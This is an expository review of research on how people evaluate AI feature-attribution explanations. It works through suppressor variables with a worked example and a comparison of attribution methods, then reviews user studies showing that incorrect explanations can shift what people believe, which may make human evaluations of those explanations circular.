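# Circular reinforcement of wrong beliefs when people evaluate AI explanations

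## How people are used to test explanations, and how the test can become circular

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that develops explanation methods, which are procedures meant to show people why an AI model gave a particular output. Because the explanations are for people, researchers often test these methods by asking participants to rate the explanations, correct them or use them to make decisions. Such a test is only as reliable as the participants' judgement. It can fail through circular reinforcement, in which people adapt their judgement to incorrect explanations and then use that judgement to approve such explanations.

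Suppose a doctor uses a model that estimates whether a patient has a certain disease. With each estimate, the doctor sees a heatmap of the patient's record, with the most important entries in red. The disease is related to blood pressure and has nothing to do with age. But normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model uses age to correct the reading, and the age entry is red for patient after patient. The doctor had never thought of age as a sign of this disease, but after a few hundred patients it starts to seem like one. When the hospital then asks whether the heatmaps are any good, the doctor approves of them because age now seems like something they should highlight.

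The doctor is hypothetical. The medical details come from *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses them to illustrate a suppressor variable, which is a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

The doctor's heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature by its importance. A feature can be a pixel, a word, a point on a heart trace or an entry in a patient's record. Feature attribution is the most common kind of explanation in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 healthcare studies that tested explanations on users, and 58 of them presented feature importance.

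### Four ways to test explanations on people

Many explanation methods are never tested with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainability, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported a test with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included tests with users. They also note that many of the 128 tests only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with a plainly worse alternative.

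In one approach, experts mark the right features beforehand. For example, a radiologist outlines the patch of a mammogram that looks cancerous, and researchers score each heatmap by how well it overlaps with the outline. A low score could mean that the explanation method misreported what the model relied on, or that the model relied on something outside the outline.

It takes less effort to show people the explanations and then ask for a rating, usually as agreement or disagreement with a few statements. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 studies and list 25 that looked at whether an explanation contained what users expected to see, 11 at whether it was medically accurate, and one at whether it was correct about the model. Users clearly care whether an explanation matches their expectations. In one of the reviewed studies, participants said they could continue with confidence because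 the regions the system had marked matched the ones they had picked themselves. Satisfaction is an even weaker signal of correctness. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that teaches chess to argue that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are correct.

In forward simulation, participants see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output, rather than giving an opinion. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this test with 200 people. Each trial showed a jagged random curve with a hidden peak or valley, and a simulated AI classified the curve as A or B depending on which it contained. A heatmap marked the location of the hidden feature but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted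 the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that 100, 85, 70 or 55% of the highlighted area covered the true location, depending on the group.

Average accuracy was 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5% in the groups with 100, 85, 70 and 55% correctness, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55% correctness, but the comparison between 100 and 85% was inconclusive. Even among the 51 people who saw correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and 9 of those 23 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings matched their performance only loosely. In the 55% group, whose accuracy was close to chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group.

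The remaining approach measures joint performance, which is how well a person decides with the AI's help. Researchers compare people working alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. The explanation is useful if people decide better with it than with the advice alone. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They found that advice tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, found the same pattern in most of the literature. They argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's recommendation.

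### Three meanings of "incorrect"

Researchers who write about incorrect explanations do not always mean the same thing, and the differences matter for what a study can tell us.

An explanation can look sensible but be wrong about the model. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise a class by a watermark that appears on most pictures of that class. A heatmap that marks the object and ignores the watermark would then misdescribe how the classifier works.

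An explanation can also be wrong about the world. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of an X-ray diagnosis whose explanation refers to parts of the anatomy. If the system has labelled those parts incorrectly, the explanation is medically false. They distinguish this kind of error from a mismatch with what the user expected, since users can expect the wrong thing.

Finally, an explanation can be inconsistent with the advice it accompanies. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an AI suggests the species of a bird and shows two example pictures as support. The researchers count the explanation as low-quality if only one picture shows the suggested species.

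These faults don't always occur together. Baer and colleagues point out that a model can learn a spurious pattern, in which case an explanation that describes the pattern accurately is right about the model but wrong about the task. In their own experiment, an explanation that was right about the model was also right about the task, because the simulated AI always followed the true rule. The doctor's heatmap is a borderline case. The model takes age as an input and would do worse without it, so the red entry is accurate in a sense, but it is wrong as a statement about the disease, which is how the doctor reads it. Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" is even a clear idea when the model uses the feature only to cancel noise.

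Who can judge an explanation also depends on which sense is meant. A doctor can compare an explanation with medical knowledge, and anyone who can tell the birds apart can see that a picture shows the wrong one. But nobody can tell whether a heatmap is faithful to the model just by looking at it.

### The claim of circular reinforcement

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Haufe and colleagues mainly object that researchers invent explanation methods without first defining what a correct explanation would be. They regard asking people to judge explanations, an obvious way to fill that gap, as important but insufficient, because human judges can err in two directions.

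An expert judging explanations may reject a correct one. Models can pick up complex statistical patterns that no human expert knows about, and an explanation that reveals such a pattern will look like a mistake. The expert may also accept an incorrect explanation because it repeats a wrong belief that they hold on weak evidence. In both cases the expert, not the explanation method, causes the misjudgment.

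According to the circularity claim, the explanation method can itself cause the wrong belief. People may adapt to explanations that are consistently incorrect, then confirm the error when they judge those explanations. Haufe and colleagues make this claim in one sentence, with a suppressor variable as the example, and ran no experiment to test it. Their formal results concern what explanation methods compute, and how people respond to the output is a separate, empirical question.

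Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. An explanation method makes the same error over and over, so that there is something for people to learn.
2. People who see the explanations come to believe the error.
3. Researchers ask these people to judge explanations, and the changed belief becomes the yardstick.
4. The incorrect explanations match the yardstick and pass.
5. Because they passed, developers keep the method or adjust it towards what the judges liked, and the next users see more of the same error.

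The argument depends on every one of these steps. If the errors are scattered, people have no particular falsehood to pick up. The forward simulation experiment is therefore of limited use here, because Baer and colleagues shifted their heatmaps left or right at random, so the explanations were not wrong in a consistent direction. Step 2 is easy to imagine, since users tend to turn explanations of single outputs into general beliefs about a model, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports in its overview of earlier studies. But a doctor who knows the research on the disease may never take that step. Step 3 fails if the judges have not seen the method's earlier output. Without step 5, the test is still contaminated, but the process is not circular.

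This kind of error is also harder to average out than ordinary human error. A larger panel dilutes many of the experts' wrong beliefs when those beliefs vary from person to person. But if everyone on the panel has learned from the same heatmaps, they make similar mistakes, and adding more such people makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

The four kinds of test do not seem equally prone to circularity. Ratings are the most vulnerable, since the rater's opinion is the whole measurement. Marking features beforehand is less safe than it looks, because a radiologist who draws the outline before seeing the heatmap for that image may have spent a year looking at heatmaps for other images. In forward simulation, the answer key is the model's output, which participants' beliefs cannot alter. But a good score only shows that people can predict the model. A doctor who has learned that age matters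 to the model could score well while being wrong about the disease. The risk in joint performance depends on where the correct answers come from. A later laboratory result would reveal the mistake of a doctor who gives weight to age for no reason, but a diagnosis agreed by colleagues who use the same system might not.

### Deference, learning and circular reinforcement

Deference means following AI advice at the moment it is given, which requires no change of belief. Researchers usually measure it by having people answer the same question twice. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified birds from pictures, first alone and then with the AI's advice and an explanation, which was sometimes incorrect even though the advice was correct. Two ratios summarise the outcome. The first is how often people switched to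 the AI's answer when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) likewise looks separately at the cases where a person's first choice differed from the AI's advice.

These are sensible measures of what happens within a single decision, but they don't show what the person would answer the next day without the AI. A doctor in a hurry may accept the model's estimate, still think that age is irrelevant, and rate the heatmaps poorly when the hospital asks. Another doctor may overrule the model often and still absorb the idea that age matters. Only the second doctor is at risk of circular reinforcement, but a study of deference would identify the first doctor instead. To find the second, researchers need to measure carry-over, the effect of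 earlier explanations or advice on judgements that people later make without them. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer et al., 2024) did this by also testing what people could do once the AI support was gone.

When explanations are correct, carry-over is learning, which is often the goal. Some researchers hope that explanation methods will reveal unknown associations, such as a combination of genes behind a disease, and a scientist whose beliefs did not change after seeing such an explanation would have gained nothing from it. Explanations can also be used for teaching. Morrison and colleagues warn that non-experts may learn incorrect information about a bird from an incorrect explanation, but they would learn from correct explanations by the same process.

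Comparing people's beliefs before and after they see the heatmaps therefore cannot show that anything has gone wrong. The doctor who now associates age with the disease would look the same in the data as a doctor who learned a real warning sign from a better system, because both changed their minds and both approve of the heatmaps. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about whether age actually matters, and that evidence must come from a source other than the heatmaps or the people who learned from them.

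## How an explanation method can be wrong in the same way every time

Circular reinforcement requires a consistent error, because random errors contradict one another. Suppose an explanation method marks one of 50 irrelevant entries in each patient's record at random. After 300 patients, a doctor will have seen each of these entries marked about six times. If the method instead marks the same irrelevant entry every time, such as age, the doctor will have seen it marked 300 times.

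A consistent error also looks like a discovery because it survives the checks that normally expose a fluke. It recurs in new patients, at another hospital, and after the developers retrain the model. Suppressor variables can cause such errors. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a suppressor has a stable relationship with the feature whose noise it helps remove, so an explanation method may highlight the suppressor repeatedly.

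### A worked example

Haufe first used the following example in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. Each case belongs to class +1 or class −1, with equal probability, and a model has to work out which from two features. The informative feature, x₁, is the class plus some noise. The noise feature, x₂, is only noise:

x₁ = z + h₁

x₂ = h₂

Here z is the class, and h₁ and h₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The two noise terms have correlation c, but both are independent of the class. Guessing the class from x₂ alone is therefore no better than chance.

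But x₂ is still useful, because it gives away part of the noise in x₁. If x₂ is unusually low and the correlation is positive, then h₁ is probably low too, and x₁ understates the class. The best linear correction is to subtract (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ from x₁. The best model therefore computes

x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂

and predicts class +1 if the result is positive. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate the problem with s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. The factor c·s₁/s₂ is then about 1.01. Scaled to unit length, so that their squares add up to one, the two weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the noise feature. Anyone who reads weights as importance would conclude that the two features matter equally.

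In one case from class +1, h₁ is −1.2 and h₂ is −1.0. The model's inputs are x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1.0. Using x₁ alone, it would wrongly predict class −1. With the correction, its output is −0.2 + 1.01 = 0.81, which is positive, so it correctly predicts class +1. An explanation that divides the credit for this prediction between the two features may give most of it to x₂.

The best possible model has these weights, so more data and better training bring a model closer to them. Wilming and colleagues note that other values of s₁, s₂ and c make the noise feature's weight more than twice that of the informative feature.

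### Blood pressure, blood sugar and sex

In the doctor example, blood pressure is x₁ and age is x₂. The model corrects for age by lowering its prediction for older patients. If the heatmap also shows whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction, the doctor will see that old age counts as evidence against the disease, and may conclude that the disease mostly affects the young.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, glucose starts at 85, rises by 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, and is 40 higher if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. The formula predicts a reading of 125 both for someone with diabetes who ate no carbohydrate and for someone without diabetes who ate 100 grams. For a given reading, a good model therefore estimates a lower probability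 of diabetes when breakfast was large, and the usual feature attributions show carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes. A careless reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Most people would spot the mistake in the breakfast example because they know that one meal does not prevent diabetes, but the mistake is harder to spot when the false conclusion is medically plausible. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for sex will diagnose more accurately, but a clinician who sees sex highlighted could easily believe it is a risk factor.

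### Why a faithfulness metric does not catch the error

Researchers who distrust human judges often use a faithfulness metric, a computed score meant to measure how well an explanation reflects the model. They usually remove a feature the explanation marked as important and check whether the model performs worse. If it does, they count the explanation as faithful.

In the worked example, the correction reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.89 to 0.54. The class signal has size 1, so the model is right whenever the noise doesn't push the result past zero. The normal distribution function gives the probability of this as 96.9% with both features (evaluated at 1/0.54, or 1.86) and 86.8% without x₂ (at 1/0.89, or 1.12). Removing x₂ lowers accuracy by ten percentage points even though it carries no information about the class, so an explanation that marked it as important looks faithful.

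Some versions of the metric retrain the model after removing the feature, in case accuracy dropped only because the model was missing an input it expects. Retraining makes no difference here, because the best model on x₁ alone also predicts +1 whenever x₁ is positive. Another common version shuffles the values of x₂ between cases. The model then subtracts noise that belongs to a different case, and accuracy falls further, to about 81%.

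The metric still ranks the features correctly. Removing x₁ reduces the model to guessing, a much larger drop than removing the noise feature causes, and Wilming and colleagues likewise find that pixel flipping, a widely used removal test, gives the informative feature the higher score. But the noise feature's score is still above zero, so a researcher who uses the metric to decide which features belong in an explanation will keep it. Haufe and colleagues argue that neither the metrics nor the explanation methods properly account for how the features in the data depend on one another. Some explanation methods also work by removing features, so their agreement with a faithfulness metric is weak evidence that their explanations are correct.

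### The statistical association property

In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues proposed a minimum condition for ruling out this error. Haufe and colleagues call this condition the statistical association property. A feature attribution method has the property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target, which is what the model is supposed to predict. In practice, "non-zero" means statistically distinguishable from zero. In the worked example, x₂ and the class are independent, so a method with the property must give x₂ a score of zero.

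Wilming and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically what common methods do in this example. The table shows the results of several of these methods for x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1.0, using the unit-length weights.

| Method | What it computes | Informative feature | Noise feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes as the feature changes | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME | The weights of a simple model fitted around one case | roughly proportional to 0.70 | roughly proportional to −0.71 |
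| Integrated gradients | The gradient added up along a path from a baseline input, here zero | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| SHAP, marginal | The feature's average contribution, ignoring correlations | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| SHAP, conditional | The feature's average contribution, allowing for correlations | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change to the input that reaches the decision boundary | change by −0.40 | change by 0.41 |
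| Pattern | The covariance between the feature and the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

In this extreme case, every method except Pattern gives the noise feature a non-zero score, and both forms of SHAP give it more credit than the informative feature. Averaged over all cases, the noise feature's marginal SHAP scores are about half the size of the informative feature's. Several methods agree closely with one another, but only because they reduce to the same weights when the model is linear. A doctor who checked the heatmap against a second method could easily find the same mistake in both.

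Conditional SHAP's failure is the most surprising, because the method does use the correlations in the data. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction that each feature causes. With two features, if x₂ is added first, the prediction doesn't change, because x₂ alone carries no information about the class. If x₂ is added after x₁, it reveals some of the noise in x₁ and so shifts the prediction. SHAP averages zero and this shift, so it gives x₂ a nonzero attribution.

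Pattern, the method Haufe proposed in 2014, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Once the model has cancelled the noise, no trace of x₂ remains in the output, so the covariance is zero. This requires the model to have learned the cancellation properly. A linear model that corrected too little would leave some of the shared noise in its output, and Pattern would then give x₂ a non-zero score. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies Pattern to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights also highlight places that have no relevant signal and only help to cancel noise.

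Pattern is limited to linear models, but researchers have extended it in two directions. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatternGAM, which is for models that add up one curve per feature. A curve can slope steeply for a suppressor, even though people often regard these models as self-explanatory because they can look at each curve. PatternGAM rescales each curve by relating it to the target separately, and the rescaled curves have the property. Suppression also occurs in real data. When Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records, they found that the model used one feature that carried no information about mortality, and used another, somewhat informative feature in the opposite direction.

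Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal to explain single predictions by more complex models. It starts with a simple linear approximation of the model around one case, such as LIME produces. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training examples. This only works if there is enough representative training data near the case and a given position means the same thing in every input, as in brain scans taken from a standard angle but not in holiday photographs. In tests on artificial images, PatternLocal mostly beat other explanation methods, though in one setting with shifted and rotated shapes it did no better than a simple edge-detection filter, and sometimes did worse.

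### What the property leaves out

The property is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it, and so would one that got the direction of an effect wrong. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises with body mass index. Among patients with the same blood sugar measurements, however, those with a higher index were less likely to have diabetes, because their weight already accounted for some of the raised blood sugar. The Shapley values indicated that a high index lowered the risk. This non-zero score satisfies the property, since body mass index is associated with diabetes in these data, but a doctor who believed the explanation would wrongly conclude that patients with a high index are less likely to have diabetes.

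The property can also be too strict when features matter only in combination. Suppose the target is positive when two independent, symmetrically distributed quantities have the same sign, and negative otherwise. Neither quantity alone predicts the target, but together they determine it. Taken literally, the property would require both to score zero. Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a problem of this kind with an added suppressor. It gave the suppressor almost no importance and kept the scores of the two features that jointly carried the information, which is sensible even though it violates the literal definition.

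Martin and Haufe conclude that looking at features one at a time cannot be enough. They also conclude that when a feature matters only in the presence of others, one has to know what causes what, in addition to having the data, to tell whether it is a suppressor or a real part of a combination. Their method, cc-Shapley, uses a diagram of the causes. In the breakfast example, it gives carbohydrate a score of zero and counts the help carbohydrate gives in interpreting the glucose test as part of the importance of glucose. However, someone has to supply the diagram or infer it from data under further assumptions, and in many machine learning applications nobody knows it.

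### True to the model or true to the data

One can object, as with the doctor's heatmap, that an attribution to a suppressor is right about the model and wrong only as a claim about the world. The model in the worked example subtracts x₂, so changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give the best-known version of this distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, although they were writing about the two forms of SHAP rather than about suppressors. They argue that neither form is better in general. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among correlated features. In one of their examples, a model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict deaths. The model never received body mass index,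 but conditional SHAP credited it too because it is correlated with features that the model used.

Chen and colleagues tested the distinction on two tasks. In the first, a model estimated the risk that loan applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional SHAP, then set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average value. The estimated risk fell much more when the ranking came from marginal SHAP. In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes from a model that used few features. They conclude that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications, where the goal is to explain the model itself.

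The loan test measures success by the model's own output, so it favours explanations that describe the model. That may be enough for an applicant who only wants the loan, but a bank that wants fewer defaults needs to know whether the changes would make the applicant more likely to repay, which the test did not measure. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods (2021)* makes the related criticism that the "true to the model" option separates the model from the setting in which people use it, and so gives little help in judging the model's effect on real populations.

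Conditional SHAP, which is true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense, does not solve the problem of suppressors either. In the worked example, it gives credit to the suppressor, which is correlated with an informative feature. Choosing between the two forms of SHAP therefore does not determine whether a method has the statistical association property.

Haufe and colleagues accept that some people, such as a developer who wants to delete unused inputs, only need to know which inputs a model uses. But they argue that most uses of explanations also require a statement about the world. A doctor who checks a heatmap against medical knowledge may reject a good model because the heatmap highlights age. A scientist who looks for causes of a disease will waste time on a suppressor. A patient who changes a suppressor may change the model's estimate but not the illness. A regulator who sees that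 a hiring model gives weight to sex cannot tell from this whether the model discriminates, because it may be using sex to remove a difference between men and women from another feature.

This reply seems right that most users need something else, but the attribution can still describe the model accurately. Whether an accurate description leads to circular reinforcement depends on how people read it. A doctor who understood that the model used age only as a correction would learn something true from the heatmap. But the heatmap doesn't show how the model used age, because a correction and a warning sign can have the same colour.

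### Errors that follow what stands out in an image

Some consistent errors cannot be defended by saying that the explanation is true to the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. They then used five common feature attribution methods to produce heatmaps for test images with and without the watermark.

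The networks had learned different things. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network trained with the watermark as a clue scored 0.92 on similar images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The network trained with watermarks spread evenly across cats and dogs scored 0.89 in both tests. But the heatmaps highlighted the watermark for all three networks, including the one that had never seen it in training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been a clue in training.

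The highlighting had some basis for the network that had never seen a watermark, since its score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. But a user looking for signs that a network relied on the watermark would have found them in all three cases and been right about only one. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on the network at all. This kind of error is as consistent as the one caused by a suppressor, and it leads people to believe something false about the model itself.

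## How incorrect explanations change what users believe

A consistent error can make a test circular only if the people who see it come to believe it. To find out, researchers have to measure whether people still hold the belief once the AI's advice is gone. Most experiments on explanations stop while the advice is still on the screen, so the direct evidence comes from a handful of studies, each covering only part of the question.

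### Beliefs before and after explanations

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured what people believed before and after seeing explanations. They applied standard explanation methods to working models and did not make any explanations wrong on purpose, so their two experiments test whether explanations in general change beliefs.

In the first experiment, 607 laypeople played an investment game for real money. In each round, a player received 10 units and saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. The player could keep the 10 units or invest them, ending up with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so investing was worthwhile if the chance of repayment was above 50%. Players made 10 decisions alone, 20 with an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay, and a final 10 alone. The last 10 borrowers were the same as the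 first 10, though the researchers did not point this out. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw coloured bars, produced by LIME, that showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the prediction. Players did not find out during the game whether a borrower had repaid.

Bauer and colleagues inferred players' beliefs by estimating how strongly each characteristic influenced whether they invested. Players who saw only predictions relied less on the characteristics while they had the AI, but after it was removed, their choices showed no significant change from the first round. The explanations had a lasting effect, raising the weight players gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%. LIME marked these two characteristics as most important, and in both cases the bars agreed with what players already thought.

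The result for agreeableness was different. Players had relied on it more than on anything else at the start, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the prediction. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars, then went back to relying on it as before when the bars disappeared. They had deferred to the bars without learning from them, but researchers who had stopped the experiment while the bars were still visible would have taken this for a change of mind.

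Players learned a largely false lesson about competitiveness. The most competitive borrowers repaid in 77% of cases and the others in 80%. Players had mistrusted competitive borrowers from the start, investing in 56% of them compared with 70% of the others. In the final round, players who had seen explanations invested in only 45% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 55% for players who had seen only predictions. The players who had seen explanations were also less accurate overall, at 56.5% compared with 62.7%. Players received no feedback, so they couldn't know that investing every time would have been right in nearly four cases out of five.

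LIME may still have described the model accurately. If a model uses competitiveness in combination with other characteristics, users can infer little about competitive people in general from a long bar. Bauer and colleagues attribute the loss to players giving too much weight to one bar and too little to the prediction itself. These players overruled favourable predictions about the most competitive borrowers 47% of the time, compared with 21% in the other group.

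The second experiment measured beliefs directly. The participants were 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 14 years' experience. They estimated the price per square metre of flats that differed only in their city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the Greens' share of the vote in the district. In the main task, participants in three groups priced eight flats. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's predictions, and one saw the predictions and SHAP values in euros. Before and after this task, participants set sliders to show how many euros they thought each characteristic added or subtracted.

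Between the two rounds, the experts' slider settings shifted by an average of 166 euros without AI, 165 euros with predictions alone and 299 euros with explanations. The shift with explanations was towards the SHAP values. For every extra 100 euros in a characteristic's SHAP value, final beliefs were about 28 euros higher among experts who had seen that value, compared with 3 euros among those who had worked without AI.

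How much the experts learned depended on what they already thought. When a SHAP value pointed in the same direction as an expert's original belief, an extra 100 euros in the SHAP value was associated with a final belief about 47 euros higher, compared with about 30 euros when it pointed in the opposite direction. The gap was widest for beliefs that experts held with confidence, at 45 euros compared with 15. For beliefs they were less sure of, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

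Bauer and colleagues regard this as confirmation bias, because by Bayes' rule evidence should count the same whether or not it agrees with what one already believes. That is a little harsh, since an expert who doesn't know whether to trust SHAP has some reason to trust it less when it contradicts something they know well. But the expert is then using the belief to judge the explanation, which protects the belief if it is wrong. Haufe and colleagues worried about experts who accept an incorrect explanation because it matches a wrong belief. The property experts' results suggest that such an explanation would also strengthen the belief.

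A doctor who is certain that age has nothing to do with a disease should therefore be fairly hard to mislead. The doctor in the earlier example had never thought about age. That is closer to the property experts' uncertain beliefs, which moved towards the SHAP values fairly readily in either direction.

The experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations to a city that the model's training data did not include. At the end, each of them priced one flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had been about 650 euros for a high share of Green voters and about minus 610 euros for a low share. In Chemnitz, experts who had seen these values gave an average price of 6,092 euros in a district with many Green voters and 3,140 euros in a district with few. Experts who had worked without AI gave averages of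 5,231 and 4,752 euros.

The explanations widened the gap between the two kinds of district from about 480 euros to about 2,950, more than twice the gap in the SHAP values. Each expert gave only one price, so the averages rest on few people, and the effect in districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. The experts' prices were also not significantly less accurate. Still, if beliefs spread this easily, a doctor who formed a belief about age from one hospital's heatmaps could apply it to a different disease or when testing a different system.

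### Why repetition persuades

The property experts saw eight explanations and the investors saw 20, but a doctor who works with heatmaps every day soon sees hundreds. How much these should change the doctor's beliefs depends on whether each new heatmap adds evidence.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that age matters for a disease (odds of 1 to 4), and that seeing a heatmap with age marked in red doubles those odds. If five such heatmaps count as independent evidence, the odds double five times, to 32 to 4, and the doctor should be 89% sure that age matters. If all five repeat the same piece of evidence, the odds double only once, to 2 to 4, and the doctor should be 33% sure.

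Which figure is right depends on how the explanation method makes mistakes. Suppose it always marks a relevant feature red, and marks an irrelevant one red half the time. One red entry for age is then twice as likely if age matters as if it doesn't, which gives the doubling. If the mistakes are independent from patient to patient, an irrelevant feature has only a 1 in 32 chance of being red for all five, so five red entries are strong evidence that age matters. But if the mistakes are consistent, half of the irrelevant features are red for every patient and the other half never are. A feature that is red once will be red every time, so the other four heatmaps add no evidence.

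Real methods presumably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose that one irrelevant feature in ten is red for every patient, and that the others turn red at random, often enough to keep the overall rate at one half. Five red entries then justify a belief of about 68%. More heatmaps can't raise the justified belief above 71%, because age could still be one of the irrelevant features that are always red.

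Repetition is good evidence that an explanation is not a fluke, but not that it is free of consistent error. Treating repeated evidence as independent is a mistake economists call correlation neglect. A doctor could easily make it with heatmaps, since each one shows a different patient and so looks like a new observation. Bauer and colleagues did not vary the number of explanations, so their experiments can't show whether people make this mistake. The calculation shows only how much it would shift their beliefs if they did.

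### Incorrect explanations of correct advice

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues deliberately gave some participants incorrect explanations. The 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After reading a description of each style, they classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, and then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct. The researchers used a language model to write the incorrect explanations. These described features of a different style from the one the AI had named, so they were inconsistent with the advice and wrong about architecture, but they mentioned only things that participants could see in the photograph.

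The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of each group of 40 people. The figures for the first test are calculated from the improvements the researchers report. The last column is a score for how well people described the three styles at the end.

| Support in the main task | Alone, before | With support | Alone, afterwards | Describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
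| Advice only | 52 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Advice with correct explanations | 59 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 52 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

Once they were working alone again, people who had seen correct explanations classified 72.5% of the buildings correctly, compared with 63.3% for people who had seen incorrect ones. With six buildings in the test, the gap is about half a building per person. It is not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .085 after correction for multiple comparisons). In an earlier version of *Don't be Fooled*, the researchers called the difference significant and counted it as support for their hypothesis that incorrect explanations leave people less able to do the task. In the published version, they conclude that the data do not support the hypothesis, although the abstract still mentions impaired knowledge.

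Much of the gap also existed before anyone had seen the AI, when the group with correct explanations was already about seven points ahead. That group then improved by 13.7 points and the group with incorrect explanations by 11.2, a difference of 2.5 points that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

The group with incorrect explanations scored about 12 percentage points higher than the group without AI, which classified 51.3% correctly. People apparently learned something about the styles from the twelve correct answers, regardless of the explanations shown with them.

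Spitzer and colleagues also stress how far accuracy fell when the support ended. But accuracy with support includes answers that people copied from an AI that was always right, so a fall does not show that anyone lost knowledge. Accuracy also fell by almost the same amount after incorrect explanations (22.7 points) as after advice alone (22.5 points).

The better evidence of harm comes from the descriptions and explanations of each style that people wrote in their own words at the end of the experiment. A language model scored these answers against the correct descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored lowest, at 54.6%. After correction, this was significantly lower than the score for people who had seen advice alone (62.4%, p = .046), but not significantly lower than the scores for people who had seen correct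 explanations (60.0%, p = .104) or had no AI (57.2%, p = .241).

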